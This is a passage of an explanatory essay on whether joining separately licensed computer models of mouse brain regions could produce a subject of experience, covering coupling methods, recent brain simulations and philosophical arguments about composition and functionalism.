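# Joining models of separate brain regions: could the whole have experiences that no part has?

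## What is a region-by-region rule, and what might it miss?

Neuroscientists build computer models of parts of the brain to learn how those parts work and what goes wrong in them during illness. Models of mammal brains usually cover a single region or part of one. A government that wanted to prevent artificial sentience, the capacity of a program or machine to suffer or feel pleasure, might therefore inspect the models one region at a time and permit each one that seems incapable of feeling. But laboratories can also connect models to each other, and nobody would have inspected the combined model.

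In a hypothetical case, four laboratories hold permits for models of the mouse brain: one for the visual cortex, one for the motor cortex, one for the thalamus and one for the prefrontal cortex. A regulator examined each model by itself, decided that it feels nothing, and issued a permit. A fifth laboratory, which has never built a brain model, takes copies of the four and writes software that passes activity between them while they all run. No permit authorizes or prohibits that software.

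### What the four regions do

The visual cortex, at the back of the brain, processes what the eyes take in. Many of its neurons respond to one kind of feature in one part of the field of view, such as an edge at a certain angle or a movement in a certain direction. The motor cortex lies further forward and helps plan and control voluntary movement. Its activity reaches the muscles through long fibres that some of its cells send towards the spinal cord.

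All the senses except smell send their signals to the cortex through the thalamus, which sits deep beneath it, according to *Emergent Aspects of the Integration of Sensory and Motor Functions*, a review that treats the human thalamus as a hub and not merely a relay station. Part of the reason is that the cortex also sends signals to the thalamus. *Building thalamic neuronal networks during mouse development* describes "higher-order" clusters of thalamic cells that take their main input from the cortex and help to link one cortical area to another. The thalamus also has a part in arousal, attention and sleep. So one of the four models in the case represents a region that does much of the connecting in a living brain.

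The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is involved in holding information in mind, pursuing goals and choosing between actions. In *A Detailed Data-Driven Network Model of Prefrontal Cortex*, Hass, Hertäg and Durstewitz (2016) gave the region's role in psychiatric disorders as one reason for modelling it.

Brain regions don't divide their work as neatly as these job descriptions suggest. *Multiregion neuronal activity*, a review of experiments that record from many regions at once, reports that an animal's ongoing movements show up in the activity of its primary visual cortex as well as in motor areas. In one visual task, neurons responded in nearly all of the 42 regions recorded. An anatomical label on a permit therefore shows a regulator where the modelled cells sit, but is a poorer guide to everything those cells take part in.

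### Kinds of brain model

A digital twin is a region model that researchers train to predict the recorded activity of a particular brain's neurons. In the leading example, *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang, Fahey and colleagues showed videos to mice, recorded neurons in the visual cortex, and trained an artificial neural network to predict each neuron's response from the video and the animal's eye position, running and pupil size. They trained most of the network on more than 900 minutes of recordings, covering about 66,000 neurons in eight mice, then froze that part and fitted only the rest to each new mouse. With less than 30 minutes of data from a new animal, the twin's predictions passed a median score of 0.65, on a scale where 1 is the best that noise in the recordings allows. A model trained from scratch on one mouse needed more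 than an hour of data to reach that score.

Such a twin need not contain anything that resembles a neuron, whereas a biophysical simulation computes voltages and currents in simulated neurons from equations of cell physiology. *Multiscale model of primary motor cortex circuits* presents one for the mouse, with over 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses, the junctions at which one neuron acts on another. *Thalamic control of sensory processing and spindles* presents another, of part of the mouse thalamus, with over 14,000 neurons. This detail takes a lot of computation. In a later study that used the motor cortex model, simulating one second took about two hours on a supercomputer.

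Builders of biophysical simulations need to know which neurons connect to which. They can get this from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous system and the synapses between them. The largest dense map for the mouse so far covers about a cubic millimetre. A connectome only describes the wiring, so researchers have to add rules for how the neurons behave before they can run a simulation.

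A brain emulation runs, and its makers intend it to reproduce a brain's processes accurately, not only its overall behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. By this standard a digital twin is a simulation, however good its predictions. The biophysical models are closer to emulation, though Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, judges that no existing brain model is fully accurate biologically.

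Coupling means connecting region models so that the activity of one becomes input to another while both run. In feedback coupling, each model sends input to the other, so a model's activity affects the input it later receives. Existing models already have inputs that could be used for coupling. The motor cortex simulation receives stand-in signals for seven thalamic and cortical regions that it does not contain, and the fifth laboratory would replace some of these signals with live output from its other models.

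### Experience and sentience

Something is a subject of experience if there is something it is like to be that thing, as there presumably is for a mouse but not for a spreadsheet. Sentience is narrower. Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, defines it as the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experiences, which is how people in animal ethics and animal law generally use the word. He warns against a looser usage among some researchers who grow neurons in dishes, who call a system sentient merely if it responds adaptively to stimuli, a standard that a thermostat nearly meets.

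Suppose the four joined models had a faint experience of a grey patch drifting to the left, which felt neither good nor bad. The joined system would be conscious but not sentient. A rule against artificial sentience would allow it to run, but a rule against any artificial consciousness would not. The usual argument for targeting sentience is that how we treat a system matters morally because the system can suffer. The argument for the broader rule is practical, because a regulator may find it easier to get evidence that a system experiences something than evidence that it minds. Birch points out that the group behind integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, has not yet offered an account of what makes an experience good or bad.

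Since nobody can prove whether an unfamiliar system is sentient, Birch proposes an intermediate category, the sentience candidate. A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. Birch acknowledges that what counts as irresponsible is a value judgement.

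### The rule and its appeal

Under a region-by-region rule, a regulator judges each region model separately and permits those it judges not to be sentient. A more cautious regulator could refuse any model that is a sentience candidate, or any that might have experiences at all. In every version, the permit covers a single model and doesn't restrict what its output may feed into. The regulator could misjudge a model, as under any licensing scheme. The particular weakness of this rule is that the joined system could be sentient even if all four judgements were correct.

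The rule's most obvious attraction is the research it would allow. *Enhanced beta power emerges from simulated parkinsonian primary motor cortex* reports more than 100,000 runs of the mouse motor cortex model, which covers only one region, in a study of Parkinson's disease. Wang and colleagues' twins let scientists keep testing a mouse's visual cortex after the tissue is gone. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, hopes that brain models will eventually help to screen drugs and reduce the need for real brain tissue, which is expensive and hard to get. A ban on all brain models would stop this work to avoid a risk that few people take seriously for a single region.

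The rule is also easy to apply, because the models already come in regional units. The Allen Institute, for example, cites a 230,000-neuron column of visual cortex to show how far mouse modelling has got. Four models need four reviews. If the regulator also had to examine every combination of them, it would need eleven more reviews, covering six pairs, four sets of three and the full set of four. With twenty models there are more than a million combinations, and the models in each combination can be wired together in different ways. No agency could review them all, so any rule that covers connections will need a way to pick out the few combinations that matter.

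Birch thinks we can doubt by default that an isolated piece of cortex is sentient, where there is no evidence to the contrary, because neuroscientists have long experimented on small pieces of cortex and nobody has raised the worry that they might be. It seems reasonable to extend the same scepticism to a computer model of such a piece. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed a principle of analogy for deciding how to treat virtual animals, and the closest analogue of a visual cortex model is a piece of visual cortex in a dish. The analogy helps much less with the fifth laboratory's system. Its nearest counterpart would be a mouse brain with most of its parts missing and four still communicating, and there is no long record of harmless experiments on anything like that.

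Even for isolated cortex, the presumption is unproven. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy sometimes disconnect a diseased hemisphere from almost everything else and leave it in the skull. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* reports sleep-like activity there while the patient is awake, which counts somewhat against awareness, but it leaves open whether that tissue has a separate consciousness. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* treats such patients as a rare chance to look for an "island of awareness", meaning a conscious brain or piece of brain with no sensory input and no way to act. A human hemisphere is much larger and more complete than any of the four models, so these cases do little to undermine the presumption about a single mouse region, but they do suggest that the presumption weakens as the isolated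 piece grows.

A regulator cannot judge from size alone when to start worrying, because what neurons do and how they connect seem to matter much more than how many there are. The column of visual cortex and the two biophysical models described above have about 254,000 neurons between them, less than half of one per cent of the roughly 70 million in a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90 per cent of the neurons, so the joined system would fall far short. Yet bees have only about a million neurons, and Birch counts them as sentience candidates. The human cerebellum has some 69 billion, over four times as many as the cortex, but he finds no evidence that it generates conscious experience.

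### A hypothetical rule

No country or state appears to license computer models of brains by region, so the rule is hypothetical. Existing legislation on machine sentience concerns legal status rather than permits. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in twelve US states since 2022 and four enacted laws, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, all of which deny legal personhood to AI systems. Some newer bills, including Missouri's, also declare AI systems non-sentient. If the fifth laboratory's system counted as AI, a law like Missouri's bill would settle its legal status without requiring anyone to examine it. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises the state measures for lacking a mechanism for scientific review and for not distinguishing today's systems from later ones.

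Writing on brain emulation has not filled the gap. The Observer Research Foundation's *Digitising Consciousness and Cognitive Sovereignty* (2026), which is mainly about India, proposes new governance to protect people whose neural data might be stolen or misused, but does not address what a model might feel. Zanichelli and colleagues leave ethics and consciousness out of their technical survey.

### Two separate worries

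One worry about a region-by-region rule is that safe parts might make an unsafe whole. Some dangers do appear only in combination. For example, shops sell bleach and ammonia separately, but mixing them produces a toxic gas. Whether experience can arise in the same way is a question for philosophy and the science of consciousness, and the answer doesn't depend on regulation.

The other worry is that permitting the parts might lead in practice to permitting the whole, which depends on how institutions behave. A regulator who has approved four regions may find it awkward to refuse a fifth, or to object when someone connects them. Either worry could be justified without the other. If joining regions could never produce a new subject of experience, permitting the whole would do no harm of this kind. If it could, a regulator who reliably checked connections might still prevent one from arising.

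A model could also grow gradually, without a fifth laboratory. Wang and colleagues trained what they call a model of the mouse visual cortex on recordings from six visual areas, and the word "region" doesn't limit how many areas such a model can cover. A laboratory could add a neighbouring area every year, each time applying for a permit for one slightly larger region, and never ask to couple two models.

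## How are models of separate brain regions joined, and what has been joined so far?

To join its four models, the fifth laboratory has to convert the numbers one model outputs into numbers another can take as input. It could use one-way piping, which passes activity from one model to another, or feedback coupling, which also passes activity back. It could also try joint training, which connects the models and then adjusts all their internal parameters together.

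### Three kinds of joint

Suppose the laboratory wants its visual model to drive its motor model by one-way piping. It feeds a video to the visual model and records the activity of every simulated neuron over time. It converts that record into input the motor model can use, which for a biophysical simulation usually means a series of electrical pulses, or spikes, arriving at particular synapses. Then it runs the motor model on those spikes. The laboratory could save the visual model's output and run the motor model days later with the same result, because nothing in the motor model can affect the visual model. Strictly speaking, that delayed run isn't coupling, because the two models aren't running together.

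Feedback coupling takes more work because the software has to keep all the models at the same simulated moment. It collects each model's current output, holds it for as long as a real signal would take to travel between the two regions, multiplies it by a set of connection weights, and adds the result to the receiving model's input. Then every model advances by one small time step, often a fraction of a millisecond, and the cycle repeats. Each model's next input depends on what the others have just done, so none can run ahead, and the whole simulation runs only as fast as its slowest model. Exchanging all this data also places heavy demands on the hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues found that the main hardware limits on simulations at the scale of a mammal's brain are now memory and the speed of the links between processors, rather than raw computing power.

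In joint training, engineers connect the models, run them together on recorded data and measure how far their predictions are from the recordings. A training algorithm then slightly changes the parameters of every model to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. An error in the predicted activity of the motor cortex can therefore lead to changes deep inside the visual model. This matters to a regulator because one-way piping and feedback coupling can leave the equations of the permitted models unchanged, but after joint training the visual model no longer matches the one described in its permit, even though its name and layout may be the same.

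### The coupling equation

Most feedback coupling fits one general form:

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(xᵢ, uᵢ + Σⱼ gᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ rⱼ(t − τᵢⱼ))

The letter i stands for the model that receives signals and j for a model that sends them. The symbols have the following meanings:

- xᵢ is the state of model i, a list of all the quantities in it that change over time, such as the voltage of each simulated neuron. The left side of the equation, dxᵢ/dt, is how fast that state is changing.
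- Fᵢ is the model's own rule for getting from its present state and input to that rate of change. It contains everything the regulator examined before issuing the permit.
- uᵢ is input from outside the joined system, such as a video for the visual model.
- rⱼ is the output of model j, for example the firing rates of its neurons.
- τᵢⱼ is the time a signal takes to get from model j to model i, so rⱼ(t − τᵢⱼ) is the output that model j produced that long ago.
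- Wᵢⱼ is a table of weights. It fixes which outputs of model j reach which inputs of model i, and with what relative strength.
- gᵢⱼ is a single number that scales the whole connection from j to i up or down.
- Σⱼ adds up the contributions from all the other models.

An engineer could multiply gᵢⱼ into the weights, but keeping it separate gives each connection a single dial, which is convenient. Setting every gᵢⱼ to zero makes the sum zero and restores four separate models, each behaving as it did when the regulator tested it. In one-way piping, gᵢⱼ is above zero and gⱼᵢ, the dial for the return path, is zero. Joint training changes the rules Fᵢ as well as the weights.

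The smallest useful example has two units, each with a single number for its state:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + g·x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + g·x₁

Here there is no outside input and no delay, and the connection has the same strength in both directions. If g is zero, the activity of each unit fades, falling to about 37 per cent of its starting value in one unit of time, which is what a time constant of 1 means.

Adding the two equations shows that the units' shared activity, x₁ + x₂, changes at a rate of −(1 − g) times itself. When g is below 1, it therefore decays with a time constant of 1/(1 − g), which is 1 when g = 0, 2 when g = 0.5 and 10 when g = 0.9. Subtracting the equations shows that the difference between the units decays with a time constant of 1/(1 + g), which gets shorter as g rises. Coupling therefore makes the units' activities converge faster and last longer. At g = 1 the shared activity never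 fades, and above 1 it grows without limit.

Suppose the first unit starts at 1 and the second at 0. With no coupling, after five units of time the first has fallen to about 0.007 and the second is still at 0. With g = 0.9 in both directions, both are at about 0.30 after the same time. If the connection runs only from the first unit to the second, at the same strength, the first again falls to 0.007 and the second is at about 0.03. A one-way connection therefore activates the second unit only briefly, while connections in both directions keep both units active for longer.

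The pair's memory of its last input lasts up to ten times as long as that of either unit alone. Nobody could discover this by testing the units separately, or by reading their equations without knowing g. But the longer memory is far from showing that the pair has experiences. A microphone in front of its own loudspeaker produces a howl that neither device produces alone, and it would be odd to conclude that the sound system feels something. The longer memory also follows from the two units and the value of g by simple algebra, and it is much less clear that experience could follow from anything in that way.

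### Why digital twins do not simply plug together

The equation requires each model to have a place for an incoming signal. Biophysical simulations generally have one, because their neurons have synapses and a programmer can add more, but the best-known digital twin, the model of mouse visual cortex by Wang and colleagues, has no such place.

That twin has four modules. The perspective module uses the video and the position of the mouse's eye to compute the image that falls on the retina. The modulation module turns running speed and pupil size into a summary of how active and alert the animal is. The core, which does most of the computing, combines the image with this summary to produce visual features that change over time. The readout module predicts each neuron's activity from a weighted combination of 512 features at one point in the visual field. Wang and colleagues trained the four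 modules together, so the twin is an example of joint training, though its modules don't correspond to brain regions.

The twin's predictions were 25 to 46 per cent more accurate than those of the previous best model, on recordings that an earlier group had used for that model. Wang and colleagues also made a twin of the mouse whose visual cortex supplied the cubic-millimetre connectome. This twin's median scores, out of a possible 1, ranged from 0.58 to 0.76 across recording sessions, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for models trained from scratch on single sessions. The twins also worked on flashing dots and drifting patterns that were not in their training videos. For neurons with a strong preference for edges at one angle, the simulated preference was typically within four degrees of the real one.

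But these tests concern what the visual cortex does when a mouse watches a screen, and the twin's inputs reflect that. The twin has no input for activity from the thalamus, the motor cortex or the prefrontal cortex. Its closest substitute for information from the rest of the brain is the mouse's running and pupil size, which reach the core as only eight numbers that apply equally to every part of the visual field.

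The laboratory couldn't get round this by forcing some of the twin's predicted neurons to fire, because the program computes their activity last and nothing else in it depends on the result. Making a hundred neurons fire in a living visual cortex causes their neighbours to respond, but overwriting a hundred predicted values in the twin changes only those values.

One workaround is to connect the models through a simulated body. The motor model could control how fast a virtual mouse runs, and the twin would accept that speed as input. This would connect the two models, and it could form a loop if running changed what the virtual mouse saw. But it would also use the twin outside the conditions it was trained on. Wang and colleagues trained it on mice that watched passively, and they acknowledge that it covers only parts of the visual system under those conditions. A prefrontal model would be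 harder to attach, since goals and memories have no obvious equivalent among the twin's inputs.

The other workaround is to retrain the twin with an extra input, say for thalamic activity. That requires recording both regions in the same animals at the same time, and it produces a new model that would presumably need a new permit. Attaching a thalamus model to the twin would also risk counting the thalamus's influence twice. The mice in the experiments had whole brains, so the activity of their visual neurons already reflected input from the thalamus and other regions, and training will have built some of that influence into the twin.

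These obstacles might not last. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes later work led by Andreas Tolias, one of Wang's co-authors. His team trains networks with about a billion parameters on simultaneous recordings of what an animal sees, how its neurons respond and what it does. A network that can take neural activity as input, as well as predict it, would have the kind of input port that the 2025 twin lacks. Laboratories might build such networks for purely scientific reasons and make coupling much easier as a side effect.

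### How much passes between real brain areas?

Even with suitable ports, the laboratory has to choose the weights. Connecting 10,000 neurons in one model to 10,000 in another could take 100 million weights in each direction, and nobody has measured most of these connections in a mouse. A connectome covering both regions would help a great deal. Simultaneous recordings suggest that a good joint might need far fewer numbers than one for each pair of neurons.

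In the key experiment, João Semedo, Adam Kohn, Byron Yu, Christian Machens and colleagues (2019) studied two neighbouring brain areas, V1 and V2. V1 is the main entry point for visual signals into the cortex, and V2 receives much of its output. The researchers recorded from groups of neurons in both areas while an animal looked at the same image repeatedly (Simons Foundation, *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another*, 2019). V1 responds slightly differently each time, even though the image hasn't changed. The researchers wanted to know whether all of these differences affect V2 or only some.

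To find out, they used a statistical method called reduced-rank regression. An ordinary regression would predict the activity of each V2 neuron separately from all the V1 neurons. Reduced-rank regression first compresses the V1 activity into a few summary numbers, each a weighted mixture of many neurons' activity, and then uses those to predict the activity of all the recorded V2 neurons. This let the researchers test how few summary numbers they could use before the predictions got worse.

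A few summary numbers were enough for the prediction. Changes in V1 activity that altered these numbers went together with changes in V2, but other changes in V1 did not, even when they were among the largest. The researchers called the set of patterns that went together with changes in V2 a communication subspace. They found no such small set of patterns when they tried to predict one group of V1 neurons from another, which suggests that the result wasn't just a product of the method.

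The weight table Wᵢⱼ in the coupling equation could therefore be the product of two much smaller tables. One compresses the sender's activity into a few channels, and the other spreads those channels over the receiver's neurons. With five channels, joining two groups of 10,000 neurons would take 100,000 weights in each direction instead of 100 million. This would make the fifth laboratory's task much easier, though it would still have to find the right channels.

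The same result would make it harder for a regulator to limit coupling by capping the number of connections between two models. Yu points out that a narrow channel can exist even if every neuron in the first area sends fibres to the second, because the way the connection weights line up creates it. Two models could therefore have millions of connections and exchange only a few independent signals. A cable carrying five numbers might look trivial to an inspector, yet come close to what V1 sends to V2 when the image stays the same.

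The evidence for the narrow channel comes from a correlational method, as the tutorial *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) acknowledges, so a third area that influences both V1 and V2 could account for some of the apparent communication between them. The 2019 experiment also measured fluctuations around the response to an unchanging image. An animal using its eyes to search for food might need a wider channel, or several different ones.

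Signals in the opposite direction seem to follow different patterns. *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas use different population activity* reports recordings from an average of 113 neurons in V1 and 29 in V2 in three anaesthetised monkeys. Activity in V2 followed related activity in V1 by 2 to 3 milliseconds. Feedback from V2 to V1 had looser timing, perhaps because some of it took a longer route through other areas. Signals from V1 to V2 dominated just after an image appeared, and feedback gradually took over. The feedback also involved different patterns of V1 activity from the signals sent to V2, so a laboratory can't get the feedback weights by reversing the weights from V1 to V2. The delays are a problem for digital twins too. The twin by Wang and colleagues advances in steps of about 33 milliseconds, one per video frame, so a signal could cross from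 V1 to V2 and back several times within one step.

The weights may also change from moment to moment. Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, tested for causal influence, not just correlation, by briefly silencing one visual area in mice while recording from another. The two areas, V1 and a higher visual area called LM, influenced each other, but which neurons each one influenced changed within about a tenth of a second. The effect of LM on V1 changed even faster when the image predicted a reward. Because the coupling equation has fixed weights, this evidence suggests it would capture an average of the real connection and miss the rapid changes. Engineers could let the weights vary with the state of the models, but they would then have many more numbers to estimate.

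*Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* describes a model built to explain how activity in a rat's auditory cortex comes to depend on which feature of a sound currently matters. The researchers joined a small, simple network representing the auditory cortex to another representing the prefrontal cortex, using links that carried only a few independent signals. They chose these links by hand to test a specific idea about how the two regions interact. The joined model performed the rats' task and reproduced the main patterns of activity in both regions. It is very simplified, but they built it in much the same way that the fifth laboratory would.

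### Proposals to train the regions together

Choosing weights by hand won't work for a whole brain. One proposal for brain emulation is designed for data that come in fragments, with single-neuron recordings from one animal, wiring from a second and scalp recordings from a third. Each region would have its own neural network, and the networks would send each other compact summaries of their activity. Engineers would train all the networks at once so that each reproduces the data from its own region and together they reproduce signals from the entire brain, such as brain waves or the overall pattern in a scan. Training would set the connections that nobody has measured to whatever values make the overall activity match those signals.

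The proposal also lets engineers improve the system one region at a time. A more realistic simulation of a region can replace the network that stood in for that region, while the other networks keep the system working. This would be awkward for a regulator who had approved the system when most of it was crude, because each replacement would look like a routine update to one region, and the connections to all the other regions would already be there.

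Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, suggests recording an animal's behaviour and the activity at many places across its brain, then training one network to predict both, with no regional models. He estimates that recording 128 places in each of 15 rodents continuously for two years would yield on the order of 100 trillion data points, similar to his estimate for the training data of GPT-4, a large language model. He makes the bold conjecture that a good enough network of this kind would have the animal's conscious states, even if nobody understood how the animal's brain produced them. In support, he notes that surgeons can trigger experiences by stimulating a living brain, but this shows only that stimulation can start an experience in a brain already able to have one. But the plan doesn't depend on the conjecture. If someone carried it out, a regulator who checked models one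 region at a time would have nothing to inspect, because the network would contain no regional models or joints between them.

### What laboratories have already joined

Researchers were already joining region models in 2012, when Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo in Canada published Spaun, a model with about 2.5 million simulated neurons. It had modules for visual areas, the prefrontal cortex, motor areas, the thalamus and the basal ganglia, which are deep brain structures that help select actions. Spaun received small images of digits and symbols and answered by drawing with a simulated arm. It could perform eight tasks, including copying a digit, recalling a list and completing a pattern, and it switched between them without changes to its wiring.

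Spaun therefore had counterparts of all four regions in the hypothetical case, and they worked together. But its neurons were simple, and its designers calculated the connections so that each module would carry out a function they had chosen. Because Spaun resembled a brain mainly in its overall organisation, it is weak evidence about what would happen if someone joined four detailed models.

The 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, has far more biological detail but does much less. It covers 86 interconnected regions, according to University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations is Changing How We* (2025). Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues report that it has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, or nearly 3,000 per neuron. The team took cell properties from one Allen Institute database and the connections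 between regions from another, so it didn't need a connectome of the whole cortex.

The simulation models each neuron as a branching tree of several hundred compartments and computes the voltage in each one. Neulite, the project behind the simulation software, calls these neuron models perisomatic. Their spike-generating ion channels are at or near the cell body, and their branches conduct signals passively, whereas the branches of real neurons also have active channels. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that the full machine needed no more than 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Even much smaller simulations with this much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

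According to the Allen Institute, the simulated cortex is in a resting state, so it isn't performing a task. Arkhipov said it lacks connections that can change with experience, the effects of neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how whole populations of neurons respond), and detailed sensory input. He also warned that running a brain model on a supercomputer doesn't make the model complete or accurate. The simulation has no thalamus, and the cortex holds only about a seventh of the mouse brain's neurons.

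Even so, a model of the whole cortex includes the visual, motor and prefrontal regions, so three of the four regions in the hypothetical case are already running together in one biophysical simulation. The fifth laboratory would only be adding the thalamus. Arkhipov describes the work as a move from modelling single areas to simulating the entire mouse brain, and he hopes for human models eventually. He also estimates that a simulation of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. He sees the shortage of biological data as the limit, so a model of that size would be possible well before anyone could make it realistic.

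Other teams have already joined more regions at human scale, with less detail in each neuron. RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that runs Fugaku, describes a 2022 simulation of the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum with 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses. It reproduced beta and gamma waves, two of the rhythms found in a resting brain. Another simulation has 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain, divided among the cortex, the structures beneath it, the brainstem and the cerebellum. Its builders connected it to a visual task, which it completed. But a model can match a brain's neuron count and still be inaccurate, because its builders have to guess or simplify most of the properties of the neurons and synapses.

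The Stanford Digital Brain Project, announced on 2 November 2026, will try to model the whole human brain in another way, by training one large AI model on brain imaging data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. Private donors are paying for the project, and Stanford declined to disclose the amount.

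The team will combine a powerful magnetic resonance scanner, which shows where activity occurs to within about a millimetre, with wearable magnetic sensors, which show when it occurs to within about a millisecond. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out ten rounds of experiments, each adding another domain of mental function to the same model. In the first round, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced.

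So far this is a plan, and The Transmitter notes doubts about whether it is feasible or scientifically useful. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, and the scanner measures only their combined effect on blood flow. The team hypothesises that a model forced to match both kinds of imaging, as well as people's behaviour, will reveal activity in finer detail than either method can record, detail that would rival recordings from electrodes inside the brain. If the hypothesis is wrong, the model may still predict scans and behaviour well, but it would be closer to a simulation than an emulation. The team intends to release its models openly, so other laboratories could attach further models to them.

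### Coupling is already routine

Many neuroscientists routinely couple models of brain regions to simulate the entire brain at a very coarse grain. Typically, a few equations describe the average activity of all the neurons in a region. The researchers estimate the weights between regions from a scan that traces the brain's large bundles of fibres. They calculate each delay by dividing the length of a bundle by the speed at which signals travel along it, so a 10-centimetre bundle with signals moving at 10 metres per second gives a delay of 10 milliseconds. Then they adjust a single parameter, the equivalent of g, until activity in the simulated regions rises and falls together roughly as it does in a real person's brain in a scanner.

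Researchers can repeat this for as many people as they have scans for. One set of models from November 2026 covers 6,986 people, with 90 regions each, for a total of 628,740 regional models. Each person's model can have up to 8,010 one-way connections between regions. In terms of the coupling equation, such a model has everything that the fifth laboratory's system has, including feedback, but it has no detail within the regions. The visual cortex, with its millions of neurons, is reduced to a few numbers that change over time. It is hard to see how a few hundred such numbers could amount to a sentience candidate when their equations would fit on a page.

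A ban on all coupling would outlaw all of these models, along with much harmless research into epilepsy, ageing and sleep. It also might not cover the Stanford model, because the team there plans to extend a single model rather than couple several.

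## Can a whole be a subject of experience when none of its parts is?

A short argument suggests that connecting region models could create a subject of experience, even if none of the models is one:

1. A complete and accurate emulation of a mouse brain would be a subject of experience.
2. No model of a single region is a subject of experience when it runs alone.
3. The emulation consists of models of single regions and the connections between them.
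4. Therefore, there is some way of connecting region models that creates a subject of experience.

This conclusion applies only to a full set of accurate models joined in the right way, and leaves open whether four crude ones would be enough. But it shows that the region-by-region rule risks the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that whatever is true of each part must be true of the whole. A regulator would make this mistake by inferring that the visual, motor, thalamic and prefrontal models together feel nothing because each of them feels nothing. The inference works only for some properties. If every tile in a floor is red, the floor is red, but a floor can be too heavy to lift even if every tile is light. The regulator needs some reason to think that lacking experience is more like being red than like being light.

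### Could any simulation be conscious?

Many people would reject the first premise because they think no simulation can be conscious. Some philosophers hold that experience requires the right biochemistry, which a computer program lacks. If they are right, region models have no experiences, whether separate or joined, and nobody needs a permit for them. A regulator who issues permits has presumably decided that these philosophers might be wrong.

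The best-known case against them is in Chalmers (1995), *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, which argues that two systems with the same functional organization have the same experiences, whatever their material. A system's functional organization is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts: how many parts there are, what states each can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the states of the others and on outside input. The match has to be fine enough to determine how the system would behave, and Chalmers thinks that in a brain the level of single neurons is probably enough.

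Suppose Chalmers is wrong, and a silicon copy of your brain with the same organization would feel nothing. Surgeons could turn you into that copy by replacing your neurons, one at a time, with chips that do the same job. During the process, your experience would have to either vanish suddenly or fade. Chalmers finds it incredible that replacing one neuron could extinguish a whole field of experience, since no known fundamental law of nature has jumps like that. If experience fades instead, then halfway through there is a person Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe sees the bright red uniforms as a tepid pink, yet he exclaims at how vivid they are and believes it, because his brain's organization hasn't changed. Joe is rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers thinks it more plausible that experience doesn't fade and that the silicon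 copy is conscious.

John Searle, who thinks experience depends on the brain's biology, suggested that the patient might know exactly what was happening and want to cry out that he was going blind, while hearing his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that such a thought would have to correspond to something in the brain, and all the processing in this brain is the same as before. Mogensen's *How to resist the fading qualia argument* offers a response that doesn't require Joe's experience to fade. It depends on an assumption about the holistic structure of conscious brain activity, which Mogensen considers its greatest weakness.

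Chalmers presents this as a plausibility argument, and it seems a good one for people. It is less direct for mice. Joe's case is troubling because he has opinions about his own experience, and a mouse may have none. Still, if organization determines what humans experience, it would be odd if mouse experience depended on something else. The argument also applies only to systems whose organization matches a brain's in fine detail. The digital twin by Wang and colleagues doesn't match that closely, so the argument gives no reason to think the twin is or isn't conscious.

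### Building a brain up instead of replacing it

In Chalmers's thought experiment, the material changes while the functioning stays constant. A laboratory that assembles an emulation region by region uses software throughout, but each added region changes the functioning.

This difference matters because Chalmers accepts that experience can fade when functioning also changes, as it does when someone falls asleep and presumably would along the evolutionary line from people back to trilobites. These cases aren't puzzling, because the ability to perceive and judge declines along with the experience. A half-built emulation is more like the sleeper than like Joe, because it may lack the regions needed to tell colours apart or form any judgement about them. It would therefore not be strange if it experienced nothing.

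The replacement argument therefore supports a conclusion only about the finished emulation. A regulator couldn't use it to determine whether experience would begin with the fourth region or the fortieth. The argument also doesn't rule out a sudden beginning, because Chalmers's objection to sudden changes in experience concerns the replacement of a single neuron. Connecting a thalamus model to three cortical models could add millions of synapses at once, and a change that large could easily make a large difference to experience.

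### What counts as a connection?

The third premise looks hard to deny, because drawing anatomical boundaries across a working emulation doesn't affect how it runs. Some influences in a brain, such as chemicals that spread through many regions at once, don't travel along fibres between regions. But an accurate emulation would need rules for how those chemicals spread, and those rules can count as connections.

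It is less clear what makes something a connection. The motor cortex simulation already runs on stand-in signals for missing regions. If these signals were perfect stand-ins, each region model would receive exactly what the other regions would have sent. Would the experience of the whole brain still occur?

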